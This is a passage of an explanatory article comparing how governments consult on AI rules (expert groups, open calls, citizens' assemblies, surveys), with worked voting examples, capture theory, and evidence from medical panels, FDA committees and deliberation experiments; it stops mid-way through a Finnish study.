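# Whose preferences shape AI rules: invited expert groups, citizens' assemblies and surveys compared

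## How governments ask for advice on AI rules

In a public consultation, a government asks people outside it for facts, opinions or recommendations before it settles a rule. Governments consult on subjects as different as bus routes and abortion law, and they used the same methods when they began to write legislation on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly after 2020. Some invite experts and interested organisations to discussions, some convene a group of ordinary citizens chosen by lot, and others commission a survey of a representative sample. Many also publish an open call for comments, which anyone may answer.

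Critics of these consultations often claim that the choice of participants decides the result, so that a group of company representatives will recommend voluntary rules where ordinary citizens would have asked for binding ones. This claim is hard to test by comparing consultations, because the methods also differ in how much participants learn, whether they talk to one another, and what the organiser asks them to produce.

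### Invited expert groups

An invited expert group is any consultation whose members the organiser picks, from a one-day roundtable to a standing advisory body. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls this kind of recruitment a "closed call" in *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*. Politicians or civil servants choose people for their expertise, experience or ties to an interest group. To set up a roundtable, an official decides what the ministry needs to know, lists the companies, associations, universities and campaign groups that seem to matter, and sends the invitations. The OECD advises officials to map the affected groups before they recruit anyone, but an official short of time can skip this step and invite existing contacts.

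Standing bodies face more formal rules. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) apply to the groups that advise the Commission, the EU's executive. A Commission department first writes the mandate, meaning the question and the kind of advice it wants. It then decides which types of member the group needs: individuals who act independently and must declare their interests; people who represent an interest shared by several organisations; organisations such as companies, trade unions and charities; or public authorities. The department normally publishes a call for applications, open for at least four weeks, for all members except public authorities and certain official bodies. When choosing among applicants, it must aim, "as far as possible", for a balance of know-how and interests, given the response to the call. The balance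 therefore depends partly on who applies, and a department that receives applications from forty companies and three charities has few charities to choose from.

These rules do not apply to one-off meetings, so the roundtable, the quickest format to organise, also gives the organiser the most discretion. US law gives agencies similar discretion even over formal committees. The US General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees, explains in *Preparing Membership Balance Plans* (2024) that a committee must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, but that each agency decides how to achieve this and need not seat equal numbers from each side.

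A dispute from outside AI suggests how the freedom to choose participants can go wrong. In February 2025 the European Commission held a "reality check" meeting with invited stakeholders before it proposed to loosen rules on companies' duties toward human rights and the environment. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that it was unclear how the Commission had chosen participants, and that it had invited far fewer civil society representatives than business ones. The Commission answered that its consultation guidelines are not binding law. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared this and three other "urgent" proposals. She based this finding on poorly justified urgency and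 missing records, so it does not settle the complaint about how the Commission chose participants.

### Open consultations

In an open consultation, a government publishes a draft or a list of questions, invites anyone to comment by a deadline and reads the responses. The standard period in the EU is 12 weeks. According to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the European Commission plans to allow itself to shorten this by up to six weeks under *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026).

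Participants in an open call select themselves. The OECD warns that comment periods favour established organisations over citizens, because a useful submission takes time and resources that most people do not have. Open calls in general over-represent people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. For this reason, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that the output of self-selected participants has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. However, an open call is the only one of these methods that guarantees people unknown to officials a way to submit objections that officials have not thought of.

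### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery (known as sortition) to resemble the population, who learn about a subject, discuss it and make recommendations. Smaller versions, most with between 15 and 100 members, are often called citizens' juries or panels.

The lottery has two stages. The organiser first posts invitations, typically 2,000 to 30,000 according to the OECD, to a random sample of the population. The organiser then draws members at random from the people who accept, within quotas that set lower and upper limits for traits such as age, sex, education and region. In an example from *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), a panel must include 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without one. Such quotas are the main way to fill panels, according to *Understanding Human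 Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, estimates that the lottery alone can take two months.

Once the members meet, experts and interested organisations brief them and answer questions. Facilitators run discussions in small groups, the members draft recommendations, and many assemblies finish with a vote on each one. The organiser decides beforehand whether a recommendation needs a bare majority or a level of support closer to consensus. The meetings take days. In 2016, for example, the Australian state of Victoria convened two juries of 43 people each on its infrastructure needs. They met for six days, spread out over time, and produced 137 recommendations.

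Even when organisers invite people at random, the volunteers are not a random sample, because almost everyone declines. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of the people contacted are willing to take part. For Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households with roughly 60,000 eligible residents, and 1,715 people volunteered for 110 seats. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were over-represented among the volunteers.

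An invented example shows what quotas can correct. Suppose a government wants 100 people to deliberate on AI rules and posts letters to 20,000 people, of whom 40 per cent have a degree and 20 per cent follow news about AI closely. Graduates are twice as likely to reply as non-graduates, and people who follow AI are four times as likely to reply as people who do not. The organiser reserves 40 seats for graduates and 60 for everyone else, but does not ask about interest in AI.

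| Group | Letters sent | Replies | Seats, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, follows AI | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 20 |
| Degree, does not follow AI | 6,400 | 160 (2.5%) | 20 |
| No degree, follows AI | 2,400 | 120 (5%) | 30 |
| No degree, does not follow AI | 9,600 | 120 (1.25%) | 30 |
| Total | 20,000 | 560 (2.8%) | 100 |

Graduates make up 57 per cent of the volunteers, and the quota reduces them to the 40 seats that match their share of the population. But half of the volunteers in each education group follow AI closely, so on average half of the assembly will too, compared with a fifth of the population. Anyone who checks the members against the census will see that education matches exactly, but will not see the skew in interest.

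Flanigan and colleagues propose that, if the organiser knows how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, the lottery should favour volunteers in inverse proportion to that likelihood. In the invented case, a volunteer who is a graduate and follows AI would have a 5 per cent chance of selection, and a non-graduate who does not follow it would have a 40 per cent chance. Multiplied by their chances of replying (10 per cent and 1.25 per cent), both come to 0.5 per cent, which is 100 seats divided by 20,000 letters. The assembly then has 20 members who follow AI, as it should.

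However, the organiser has to estimate those likelihoods, and can only do so for traits recorded both among the volunteers and in a survey of the whole population. Sometimes too few people with a particular trait volunteer. Climate Assembly UK recorded people's concern about climate change, and a proportional share for those "not at all concerned" would have been 6.5 seats, but only four such people had volunteered. A panel that is representative when drawn can also become less so when members drop out on or around the first day. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) offers a mathematical solution to this problem.

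A person who does not follow AI but volunteers for an assembly out of civic duty or curiosity may still differ from the 98 or 99 in every 100 people who ignored the invitation, and no selection algorithm can correct for this. The effect on an assembly's conclusions may be small for most topics, but a "representative" assembly is representative only on the traits the organiser measured.

### Representative surveys

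In a representative survey, a polling organisation gives a questionnaire to a sample of people drawn or weighted to match the population. The pollster may pick addresses or phone numbers at random, or fill quotas from a standing panel of people who have agreed to answer questions online. Everyone gets the same questions, usually with a sentence or two of background, and answers alone within a few minutes.

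Some people always refuse or never pick up, so the pollster weights the answers. Suppose that people without a degree make up 60 per cent of adults but only 48 per cent of respondents. Each of their answers then counts as 60/48, or 1.25 answers, and each graduate's answer counts as 40/52, or about 0.77. The corrected lottery above works on the same principle, and Flanigan and colleagues describe their algorithm as a form of reweighting. Both methods also have the same weakness. If people who care about AI are keener to answer a survey on AI, weights for age and education will not remove the difference. Pollsters do have an advantage over assembly organisers, because they ask for ten minutes rather than several weekends and can hide the topic until a person has agreed to take part.

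Governments often post online questionnaires that anyone can fill in. These are also called surveys, but they are a form of open consultation. The OECD cautions that they are not representative. Chile collected 90,804 responses to one in a constitutional process that its president announced in 2015, but a large number of responses does not guarantee that the respondents resembled the country.

| Method | Who selects participants | Group size | Information given | Contact between participants | Kind of output | Typical weakness |
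|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited expert group | The organiser | About 20 to 150 at a roundtable or workshop; often fewer in a standing body | Little; members bring their own | Direct, over one day or many meetings | Report, advice or minutes | The organiser's choice of guests and mandate can tilt the result |
| Open consultation | The participants themselves | No limit | The draft or questions | None | Separate written comments, which officials summarise | Well-resourced organisations dominate |
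| Citizens' assembly | A lottery among volunteers, within quotas | Usually 15 to 100 | Extensive: briefings and expert witnesses | Extensive, with facilitators | Joint recommendations, often with votes | Few people volunteer; slow and expensive; the organiser picks the witnesses |
| Representative survey | The pollster, by random draw or quotas | Usually 1,000 or more | A few sentences | None | Percentages | Quick opinions on unfamiliar questions; wording sways answers |

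The table also shows why direct comparisons are misleading. An assembly and an expert group differ in almost every column, so if the assembly asks for stricter rules, any of those differences might explain why.

### From hard law to self-regulation

Advice on AI rules can recommend measures that range in how binding they are. The most binding is hard law, which a court or regulator can enforce. For example, the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, attaches duties to high-risk uses in areas like employment and credit, and exposes violators to fines.

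Soft law consists of guidelines, principles, codes and standards that nobody has a legal duty to follow. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Soft law long dominated the field. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite a count of 634 soft law programmes for AI as of 2019, some 95 per cent of them from the preceding five years. (Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company.)

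Self-regulation is at the far end, with companies writing and policing their own rules. In 2023 Meta decided to share the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its language model LLaMA only with academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that someone leaked the weights to the public within about a week.

Some policy instruments combine voluntary and binding rules. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign. But Hadfield and Clark point out that companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, until formal standards replace the code. A recommendation for "a voluntary code" may therefore mean a substitute for binding law or a supplement to it. The Act, though binding, also includes a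 good deal of self-policing, because it lets most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves.

The type of rule that advisers write about may also not be the type they prefer. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, draws on three invited expert workshops held in the summer of 2023 and catalogues soft law measures for the international governance of AI. Someone counting recommendations would file it under voluntary rules, but the three state that a treaty would be preferable, though they did not expect one soon. They wrote about soft law more because the project had set out to identify what it could do than because they preferred voluntary rules.

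### Taking part, concluding and influencing

People who worry about the makeup of consultations are usually worried about regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The term describes the resulting rules, so inviting many companies to a consultation is at most a reason to look for capture.

Companies can outnumber the other members of an advisory group without shaping the resulting rule, because the group must first reach a conclusion and lawmakers must then decide whether to follow it. Suppose that a ministry invites twelve companies and three charities to advise on AI. An attendance list can prove that more companies took part, but the group might still recommend a binding law, because some large firms prefer one clear rule to a patchwork, or because the ministry asked for a draft law. Or the group might recommend a voluntary code, and parliament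 might pass a binding law anyway. In that last case, industry held most of the seats and the group reached the conclusion that critics feared, but industry had no visible influence on the rule.

Governments want to stay free to ignore advice. The European Commission, which had around 660 registered expert groups when it wrote to the European Ombudsman about them, insisted that it remains fully independent in how it assesses their advice. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to get firmer commitments. DemocracyNext urges the authority that commissions an assembly to promise publicly, before the members meet, that it will respond to their recommendations or act on them. The government of Victoria gave itself 12 months to answer its two juries. But a government can respond to advice without changing the law. To show that advice influenced a rule, a researcher has to compare drafts from before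 and after the advice, and rule out that officials had already planned the change. A company may also get its wording into the text through a private meeting, without sitting on any advisory group.

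## Theory: how membership could change a conclusion

The composition effect is the change in a group's conclusion that comes from changing its members while everything else stays the same. For example, an expert group may recommend a voluntary code because of who its members are. The simplest way this can happen is that different people hold different views, and the group adds them up. Some members may also supply the facts that the others rely on, write the first draft, or change how the others think.

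### Adding up views

Suppose a group of ten has to place a future AI rule on a scale from 1 (a purely voluntary code) to 5 (a binding law with penalties). In Panel A, four company members want a 2, three academics want a 4 and three campaigners want a 5. To make Panel B, the ministry replaces one academic and one campaigner with two more company members, who also want a 2. No one in either panel changes their mind during discussion.

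| How the group decides | Panel A (4 company, 3 academic, 3 campaign) | Panel B (6 company, 2 academic, 2 campaign) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all positions | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Majority vote (the median) | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus (each member blocks anything stricter than their own position) | 2 | 2 |

The positions add up to 35 in Panel A and 30 in Panel B, and dividing by the number of members gives the averages. A majority vote picks the median, or middle-ranked, position because no alternative can win more than half of the votes against it. The middle two members both want a 4 in Panel A and a 2 in Panel B, so the panels would choose those positions.

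Swapping two members so that the panel has six company members instead of four lowers the average by half a point, but it lowers the majority's choice by two points, from 4 to 2. As long as campaigners hold fewer than half of the seats, the majority's choice is 4 with four or fewer company members and 2 with six or more. Going from one company member to three would therefore not change the majority's choice.

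Under consensus, both panels agree on a 2. A group with one company member, five academics and four campaigners would also agree on a 2, even though its average position is 4.2. The agreed text rises to 4 only when the last company member leaves. Because a single reluctant member has the same effect as several, counting industry seats on a consensus body reveals very little beyond whether there is at least one.

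The example assumes that campaigners would rather sign a text at 2 than have no text. If they would rather walk out, the group produces nothing and the law stays as it was. When a country has no AI rules yet, that outcome suits the company members quite well. But if the country already had a binding law at 5 and the ministry asked the group to agree on a looser one, a single campaigner could block the change even if nine companies wanted it. Requiring consensus helps whoever can best do without an agreement, which tends to be the industry when governments write the first rules for a new technology.

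Stix (2021) writes in *Foundations for the future*, a paper on designing public institutions for AI, that a body coordinating its members' work amplifies only the interests they share, and that proposals outside the common position lose support. Stix adds that participants with more resources are more likely to dominate that position. The ten-person example excludes this effect by giving everyone an equal veto.

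A single scale also hides some ways that groups compromise. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's definition, in which the hardness of a law has three dimensions: obligation (whether it binds anyone), precision (how exactly it states their duties) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, interprets and enforces it). On this definition, a vague treaty is partly soft even if it is binding, which is a wider use of the term than usual. A group stuck between 2 and 4 might agree that companies "must take appropriate measures" without saying who decides what is appropriate. A researcher who only asks whether the recommended rule would bind anyone will record a win for the campaigners, even though the companies may be happy with the text.

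### Who supplies the facts

Members can also change their minds, and the people who know most about a technology are well placed to persuade the others. Suppose company engineers convince the three academics in Panel A that a mandatory test is unworkable, and the academics move from 4 to 3. The average falls to 3.2 and the majority's choice falls to 3, although the panel's membership has not changed.

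Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge about AI. Wallach and colleagues write that policymakers either lack information about the technology's opportunities and risks or depend largely on research by the companies that deploy it. According to Hadfield and Clark, legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, so almost every government effort to regulate AI has relied on standard-setting organisations outside government. They call this a democratic deficit, because technical standards also settle questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, and voters cannot hold the people who write the standards to account.

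The advice may be right despite this dependence, since the test in the example may really be unworkable. But the other members have no good way to check.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a different mechanism, in which the problem is too much information. US law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule and doesn't limit the length or number of comments. Well-funded companies can therefore send letters, data and legal arguments at every stage, and each addition makes the rulemaking harder to follow. Public interest groups have small budgets and need issues they can explain to donors, so they tend to drop out as the discussion gets more technical. Officials are then left with a one-sided record and have reason to fear lawsuits only from the companies.

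Wagner calls this information capture. Unlike bribery or the promise of a job, it can work on officials who are determined to resist industry, and it can happen even if no company is trying to manipulate anyone.

In a preliminary study of US Environmental Protection Agency rules on hazardous air pollutants, Wagner and two co-authors found that the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry per rule before publishing a proposal, compared with 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then submitted more than 76 per cent of the formal comments. Between the proposal and the final rule, the agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. This pattern is consistent with information capture, but also with an agency that habitually proposes strict rules and expects to correct them.

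It is also unclear how well the mechanism transfers to AI. Major US newspapers covered fewer than 15 per cent of those air pollution rules at all, but large AI laws get far more attention, which gives campaign groups a reason to stay involved. Information capture seems more plausible for the technical standards that fill in the details later. A balanced invitation list would be a weak defence there, because a charity with one policy officer can hold a seat and still stop reading the drafts partway through.

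### Who sets the agenda

Whoever decides which options the group discusses can change the result without changing the members or their views. If the chair of Panel A allows a vote only on options 1, 2 and 3, the majority picks 3, whereas an open vote would have produced 4.

Writing the first draft gives similar power. Lawyers who represent industry advise their clients to approach an agency before it publishes a proposal, because officials want technical information most at that point. Wagner quotes a company official who told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about spending roughly nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with supporting data, and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. Early drafts are also hard to replace. An agency that accepted a campaign group's objection to the basic design of a published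 proposal would have to issue a new proposal and invite comments again. Correcting a technical detail for a company takes much less time.

Stix expects something similar in new AI institutions, where founding members will probably set the focus and gain an advantage over those who join later.

The ministry often sets the agenda of an invited expert group. Text drafted by a company member may reflect the group's membership, but the same text drafted by a civil servant reflects the group's mandate, and different members might have signed it just as readily.

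### Like-minded company

Officials and experts can also come to see a problem as the industry does, without any exchange of favours. In the classic account of capture, groups with concentrated stakes organise better than everyone else. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry somehow persuades its regulators to think as it does. The legal scholar James Kwak told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that cultural capture is more of an outcome than a strategy. It works through non-material influences such as prestige, so officials may adopt a view because people they admire hold it.

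Something similar could happen within a group. People who already agree may hear mostly arguments for their own side and become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. If the six company members of Panel B talk mainly to one another and harden from 2 to 1, the average falls to 2.4, and the majority position and the consensus text both fall to 1, which nobody wanted at the start. Simply combining the members' starting views could not produce that result, because their average, median and lowest common position always lie within the range of those views.

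But the influence of other members could also have the opposite effect. A company member who spends six months with campaigners might move from 2 to 3. Theory does not show which effect is stronger, so finding out requires experiments that vary who sits in a group.

### Capture theory

Economists mostly trace the idea that industries control their regulators to Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, though the idea predates their interest in it. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which works primarily for its benefit. Only the state can legally coerce people, and an industry can profit from that power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hinder substitutes or help complementary products, and price controls. Stigler thought that firms usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because new firms would enter the industry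 to share the cash. For example, when he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Most voters should object to policies that benefit firms at their expense, but each voter loses a little and each firm gains a lot. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that voters therefore have little reason to learn about a policy, while firms have good reason to organise, donate and lobby. The same logic suggests that companies will be the most eager to accept a ministry's invitation and the best prepared when they arrive.

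Stigler's evidence was thin. He compared legal weight limits on trucks in 48 states in the early 1930s with the interests of farmers and railways. Limits were looser where farms used more trucks and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks competed less with trains. He read the second pattern as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that long rail journeys may be typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature serving the public would also allow them. They add that Stigler's theory fits poorly with the environmental rules that industry opposed and with the deregulation of airlines and trucking that began in the late 1970s.

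Later economists moved away from the idea that an industry simply buys what it wants. In 1976 Sam Peltzman modelled a regulator who seeks political support from both consumers and firms, and so never gives either side everything. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews this work, along with models in which the regulator knows things about a firm that the legislature does not, and the firm gains if the regulator keeps quiet. It also covers lobbying by supplying information, officials who move between government and industry jobs, threats, and influence over committees. These later models describe what could go wrong in an expert group better than Stigler's does.

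Captured advisers will not necessarily recommend soft law, because in Stigler's theory firms want the state to coerce their competitors. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI and expects large technology companies to shape AI-specific statutes in ways that entrench them. This is one reason Dickinson prefers to rely on existing general law, such as liability for harm. A licensing regime that only a few firms can afford might therefore be a better sign of capture than a voluntary code.

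Companies also disagree with one another. A large developer with a compliance department could want a 4 where a start-up wants a 2, so putting every company member at 2 was a simplification. The largest firms don't always win, either. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, which Stigler attributed to the political strength of small firms.

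Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. They ask researchers to state what the public interest would have required, in a form that others could show to be wrong, and then to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They also ask for evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

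Whether capture requires intent is debatable. Wagner's information capture can occur without anyone intending it, and Carpenter and Moss would not then count it as capture, even though the resulting rule might be the same as if it were intended. They accept that their standard may miss some cases because they think false alarms are currently much more common. Intent matters for assigning blame, but it matters less to a ministry that wants to know whether its advisers gave it skewed advice.

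Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but leaves it better than nothing. They suspect that weak capture is common. At the end of their book, they write that the more extreme diagnoses of the past are no longer supported by compelling evidence. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly treats regulation as worse than the problem it addresses in some cases but not all.

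### Other reasons to recommend soft law

A group may recommend voluntary measures because its mandate allowed nothing else. If a ministry asks Panel A to draft a code of practice, the campaigners who want a 5 will help draft one, perhaps noting their disagreement in the preface. A panel of ten campaigners would do the same. The soft law catalogue by Wallach and colleagues is a real example. Stix argues more generally that early decisions about an institution's purpose constrain what it can do later.

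Advisers may also recommend soft law because they think it suits the problem. Shaffer and Pollack collect the arguments for this view, many of them from Abbott and Snidal (2000). Parties bargain long and hard over a binding text because they will have to live with it, and the text is harder to adapt when circumstances change. Soft law, which is not binding, is easier to negotiate and leaves room to learn. Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose it when there are many parties, when the facts are uncertain or when the issue is politically charged. They see it as sometimes a step towards hard law, but often preferable in its own right.

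AI fits several of these conditions. However, the theory is about states that negotiate with one another, and not all of it applies to a ministry that advises its own parliament. Soft law lets states keep more of their sovereignty, an advantage with no obvious domestic equivalent. A parliament can also amend its own statute without the agreement of other governments, although it may struggle to find the time.

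Shaffer and Pollack also warn that states and other actors who dislike an existing binding rule, but lack the power to replace it, may promote soft law to undermine it. They illustrate such conflicts with the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. An appeal to flexibility can therefore be sincere, strategic or both, and readers can rarely tell which from the text of a recommendation.

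Finally, the government may have decided on a policy before it invited the group's members. A minister who wants a voluntary code has good reason to invite people who will endorse one. Researchers who compared many such groups would find that those with more company members recommended softer rules, but the minister's preference would have caused both the membership and the recommendations. Adding five campaigners would then have changed the report or caused a dispute, but the policy would probably have stayed the same.

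### What each explanation predicts

Almost every explanation above could account for a group full of company representatives recommending a voluntary code, so such cases do little to distinguish between them. Cases where the explanations lead to different predictions are more useful.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views, added up by average or majority | Different members with the same mandate reach different conclusions; majority decisions change abruptly when one side gains control | Very different groups agree when they have the same mandate and decision rule |
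| Members' views, under consensus | One reluctant member softens the text; further ones make little difference | The text gets steadily softer as the industry share rises |
| Industry supplies the facts or the first draft | Conclusions follow the source of the evidence or draft more closely than the number of seats | Groups with independent research and drafters reach the same conclusions |
| Like-minded company | Members' views shift during the meetings, and one-sided groups end up beyond their starting point | Views are the same before and after |
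| Capture | Policy moves toward what the firms sought, including binding rules that hurt rivals, and there is evidence that they worked for it | The result burdens the firms that lobbied hardest |
| The mandate | Groups with the same task produce the same kind of output, whoever is in them | Groups regularly go beyond their task and ask for binding law |
| Soft law suits the problem | Groups with few or no company members also choose it, mainly where facts are uncertain, and favour firmer rules as knowledge improves | Only industry-heavy groups choose it |
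| The government chose members to fit | Official statements or drafts from before the invitations already contain the conclusion | The government changes its position after the group reports |

Several explanations can be true of the same group. A ministry that wants a voluntary code may write a mandate for one, invite companies that will be comfortable with it, and sincerely believe that the technology is changing too fast for a statute. Even complete minutes might not show how much each of these affected the group's conclusion. Finding out how much the membership mattered would require a second group with the same mandate but different members.

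## Controlled experiments on who sits on a panel

Medical researchers have come closest to comparing panels that differ only in their members, because they often ask panels of doctors to score treatments, and scores are easy to compare. Political scientists have run similar experiments with groups of citizens.

### Doctors who rate their own procedures

Panels that write clinical guidelines often use a formal consensus method. Each member privately rates how appropriate a treatment is for various patients, sees the others' ratings, usually discusses the differences, and then privately rates the treatment again.

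*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. People who have to meet performance criteria are also more critical of those criteria than people who don't, and their position is closer to that of a company advising on rules for its own products. Apart from medical specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that members' characteristics affect the result.

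The review's evidence can't show why specialty matters. Surgeons may favour an operation because it pays, because patients got better after it, or because only doctors who already believed in it learned to do it.

*An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) looked more closely at specialty in England, analysing 346 participants in 20 groups. Sixteen groups met in person and four worked by post. Half of the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and the other half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Participants rated four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome on a scale from 1 to 9, and the median was the group's rating.

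Before any discussion, the mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than the GPs did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points lower. Replacing five GPs on a panel of eleven with mental health professionals would therefore raise the panel's average initial rating of the therapy by about half a point.

Discussion did not remove the gap between the mental health professionals and the GPs. Members moved about 0.3 points back towards their group's median for every point they had started above or below it. But the mental health professionals also warmed to cognitive behavioural therapy slightly more than the GPs did, so a gap of 1.2 points would shrink only to about 1.

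GPs who sat with mental health professionals gave much the same ratings as GPs who sat with other GPs. This suggests that the specialists changed the results by adding their own views to the total, not by persuading the GPs. However, the test for the effect of a mixed group averaged over all four treatments, so if the specialists raised GPs' ratings of one treatment and lowered their ratings of another, the two effects could have cancelled out.

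In the 16 groups that met in person, ratings agreed with the research evidence in only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios, and the mixed groups were less likely to agree with it than the GP-only groups. Hutchings and Raine, however, recommend panels with several specialties because such panels consider a wider range of opinions.

### Financial ties on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether to approve a drug. Some of the experts own shares in affected companies or consult for them, and the FDA lets most of these experts vote. Researchers can therefore compare members with and without financial ties who heard the same evidence on the same day.

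At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, committee members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, against 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the votes of members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

That meeting seems to have been unusual. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and found 76 with a usable vote on a specific product. They recalculated the votes without the members who had a tie to any affected company. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. No outcome switched between approval and rejection.

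The split of 31 to 8 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because part of it comes from how the margin is calculated. If twelve members vote unanimously for a drug and three of them have ties, removing those three cuts the margin from twelve votes to nine. That counts as less favourable, even though the three voted like everyone else. Many of the real votes were unanimous.

Lurie and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing individual members at meetings where the vote was split. Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). For example, if 60 in 100 members without ties supported a drug, 66 in 100 members with ties would support it. For members with a tie to a competitor of the drug's manufacturer, the ratio was 1.20, although a self-interested member should want a rival's drug to fail. Ties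 to the manufacturer had no detectable effect, but only 11 meetings were available to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

Recalculating a vote also assumes that the remaining members would have voted the same way without the others there. To check whether members influenced their colleagues, the researchers tested whether committees with a higher share of members with conflicts of interest were more likely to support the drug, and found no relationship.

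*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger dataset, with 1,379 members and 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011. According to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study, members with ties to a single firm seemed to vote with a bias, but members with ties to several firms did not. An AI company employee on an expert group has a tie to a single firm. An academic with grants from four AI companies may be less of a worry than the number of conflicts suggests.

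*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) examines an act of Congress that effectively excluded experts with conflicts of interest from committees that vote on drug approvals. Afterwards, members' average expertise fell sharply and they voted for approval more often, the opposite of what critics of industry ties would expect. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes, such as a different mix of drugs, might have contributed. But it does show a practical difficulty with changing only the membership, because in a small field excluding people with industry ties also excludes many of the people who know the most.

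The committees' patient and consumer representatives can have ties as well. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Lurie and colleagues had already counted 32 cases in which a patient group spoke at a public hearing and acknowledged money from a company with a stake in the outcome.

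### Like-minded and mixed discussion groups

The medical studies mostly measure the views members bring to a panel, while experiments with citizens better show how members influence one another, including whether like-minded groups polarise.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. People from mostly liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Because every group was like-minded, the experiment doesn't show what the same people would have concluded in mixed groups.

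Rules for discussion may keep like-minded groups from polarising. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg and colleagues (2019) divided participants in Finland by their attitude to a linguistic minority. They then randomly assigned people within each camp to groups that either talked freely or followed deliberative norms, which are rules meant to make people justify their views and listen to others. Only the groups that talked freely polarised. In *Samtal om svenskan*, a related article on combining rules with a moderator, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) note that systematic tests of such measures are still scarce.

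An earlier Finnish experiment varied who sat in each group. In spring 2012, researchers in the Turku region sorted people by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups of about eight. Each mixed group had four supporters and four opponents. All 207 participants received the same briefing, and every group had a moderator and the same written rules. The researchers scored attitudes from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favourable).

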